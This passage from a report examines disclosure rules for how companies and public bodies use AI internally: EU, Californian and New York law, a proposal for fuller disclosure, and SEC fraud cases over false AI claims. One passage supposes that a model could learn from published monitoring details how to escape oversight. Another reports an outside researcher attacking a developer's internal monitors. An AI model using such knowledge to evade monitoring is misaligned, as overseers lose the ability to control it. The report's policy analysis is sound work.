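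A register can still be a good starting point. An entry may name the supplier, which helps an investigator choose a model for comparison. It may also give the date the agency began using the system. If the agency is a public body, the investigator can then name the system in a freedom of information request and ask for its recommendations.

### What AI developers have to disclose

Companies that build advanced AI can take strategic advice from models that nobody outside has seen. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a system kept inside the company generates none of the user reports, academic research or press coverage that a released product attracts. An outsider trying to use model comparison on one of these companies might not know that the relevant model exists.

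#### The EU

It isn't settled whether the EU's AI Act covers these systems. Kwon and Casper think it probably applies once a company puts a system into service for its own use. But the Act exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development, and developers could argue that much of their internal work qualifies. Pistillo (2026) sets out the arguments on both sides in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* and calls the question open. A model that advised executives on budgets would be harder to fit into the research exemption than one that ran experiments.

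Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models must also write a report on each model describing how they have used it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. However, Kwon and Casper note that developers must produce this detailed report when they put a model on the market. For a system that never leaves the company, the main document is a general safety framework.

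#### The United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law defines catastrophic risk by harms such as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, so a developer could comply without mentioning that a model had drafted its five-year plan. The state receives the summaries in confidence and doesn't get the underlying test data.

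New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements. It also requires developers to register, so the state learns who they are but not which systems they run. Kwon and Casper found that neither law provides for independent verification or defines what it means to use a model "extensively" internally.

They also examined a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, which would let federal officials request a developer's code, data and model weights. That access could support a far better investigation than a summary would. But the bill's penalties apply only when a developer releases a system externally, and officials would need to know which company to ask.

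#### Proposals for fuller disclosure

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes questions that developers should answer about the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of models that do sensitive work inside the company. The questions also cover models that the public can use, because a released model may have privileged access to the developer's own systems.

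Two of their questions bear on who is in charge. One is how long models usually work without human direction, from seconds to days. The other is what proportion of changes to the company's training process a human expert reviews, and how. Both answers would be valuable, but experts could review 100% of the changes and still only ratify them. If they reject only 1%, the model may be very good or the experts may have stopped looking closely. To tell which, an investigator would also want to know how many deliberately planted mistakes the experts caught.

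The proposal concentrates on technical work. Its list of sensitive tasks includes research, engineering, producing training data, testing models and maintaining infrastructure, but not advice on which markets to enter, whom to merge with or when to release a product. A company could answer all the proposed questions and leave outsiders unable to tell whether its executives still set its strategy. It would help to also ask which of the company's major decisions in the past year began as a model's recommendation.

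### When companies make false claims about AI

All these rules depend on what institutions say about themselves, and some companies have claimed to use AI that they didn't have. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had said that it used AI to turn its clients' personal data into investment predictions, but the SEC found that it had no such capability. The SEC also found that Global Predictions had falsely called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. The two firms paid $400,000 in total, without admitting or denying the findings.

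Other companies have passed off human labour as AI. In April 2025 US prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors. Nate had raised more than $40 million by promising that its AI could complete a purchase on any shopping website. Prosecutors said the rate of automation was effectively zero and that contractors in the Philippines were filling in the order forms by hand.

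Nate's investors faced the identification problem in reverse. They could watch an order go through, but it would look much the same whether software or a hidden worker typed in the address. The prosecutors' case rests on how the company worked internally, which nobody could have learned from the app alone.

Investment companies and start-ups have an incentive to exaggerate their use of AI because doing so attracts money. A ministry or police force is more likely to play it down. An investigator should therefore give more weight to a disclosure that goes against the institution's interest, as when West Midlands Police admitted Copilot's error after repeated denials.

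A fund's flattering claim that AI drives its strategy may be weak evidence that it does. Suppose 90% of AI-driven funds make this claim, and so do 30% of other funds. An AI-driven fund is then three times as likely to make the claim as another fund, which is a likelihood ratio of 3. But if only one fund in ten is AI-driven, a fund that makes the claim has a 25% chance of being AI-driven. Penalties for false statements would make the claim stronger evidence if they reduced the 30%, but regulators can punish only the lies they discover.

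### Objections to wider disclosure

Requiring more disclosure would have drawbacks. Details of how a company uses AI can reveal its methods and plans. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a developer whose disclosures show, long before a new model is released, that training has begun. If a developer revealed that it had moved a large share of its computing power to internal work, rivals might speed up their own AI research.

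Openness can also help attackers. If a developer describes exactly how it monitors its models, someone trying to misuse them learns what to avoid, and a model trying to escape oversight could learn the same. If the coastal agency published the instructions it gives its AI system, a property company could tailor its consultation response to them and push the system towards protecting the company's land.

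Reporting also takes time and money. The FCA expects its simpler rules to save firms more than £100 million a year, which gives some idea of what detailed reporting costs across an industry. The FCA also found that trading venues often misreported the people behind other firms' decisions because they don't supervise those people, so adding fields doesn't help if whoever fills them in has to guess.

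Charnock and colleagues mainly reply that different readers can receive different amounts of detail. The public could get a summary, while regulators and trusted auditors see the rest under confidentiality agreements. Developers could also delay publishing some facts until rivals can no longer exploit them. To limit the burden, Charnock and colleagues suggest updating test results for each major new internal model or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Giving an outsider access probably improved security in one case they describe, in which a researcher from the evaluation organisation METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new weaknesses.

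The Dun & Bradstreet ruling applies the same principle to trade secrets by letting a court examine material that the applicant can't see. The cost objection is weaker for strategy than for trading, because strategic decisions are much rarer than trades.

Confidential disclosure, though, makes the public rely on a regulator instead of the institution, and a regulator that uses the same AI supplier, or that wants the industry to grow, may not examine the disclosures closely. Publishing totals from the institution's log of decisions would at least give the public something to check.

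Some disclosures also embarrass the institution without revealing any secret. Charnock and colleagues accept that a summary can't remove the risk that regulators will dislike what they find, but argue that developers still benefit from discovering a problem before it causes an incident. An institution whose leaders merely sign what a system proposes may disagree, and it would have the most reason to object to disclosure.

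None of the current rules would let an outsider find out how far AI steers an institution's strategy. The table shows what full compliance with each would reveal.

| Rule | Who sees the information | What it reveals | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiFIR field 57 | Financial regulators | The person or algorithm that the firm holds responsible for a trade | Advice that a trader approved, and who set the strategy |
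| GDPR rights after the two rulings | The person affected | That an automated decision took place, and how their data influenced it | Decisions that aren't about individuals, including most strategy |
| US federal AI inventory | Everyone | Which tools civilian agencies use and for what purpose | Defence and intelligence uses, and what each tool recommended |
| UK algorithmic transparency records | Everyone | How a tool fits into a decision process and what people review | How often people reject its output |
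| EU AI Act and code of practice | Mainly EU regulators | How developers use the models they put on the market | Possibly all systems that stay inside the company |
| California's SB 53 | State officials, plus a public safety framework | The developer's own view of catastrophic risk from internal use | Test data, and any influence on business strategy |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | State officials, plus a public safety framework | Much the same, plus a register of developers | Which systems each developer runs internally |
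| Charnock and colleagues' proposal (not law) | The public in summary, regulators and auditors in detail | Models' tasks, their independence and how much human review they get | Whether reviewers exercise judgement, and who sets company strategy |
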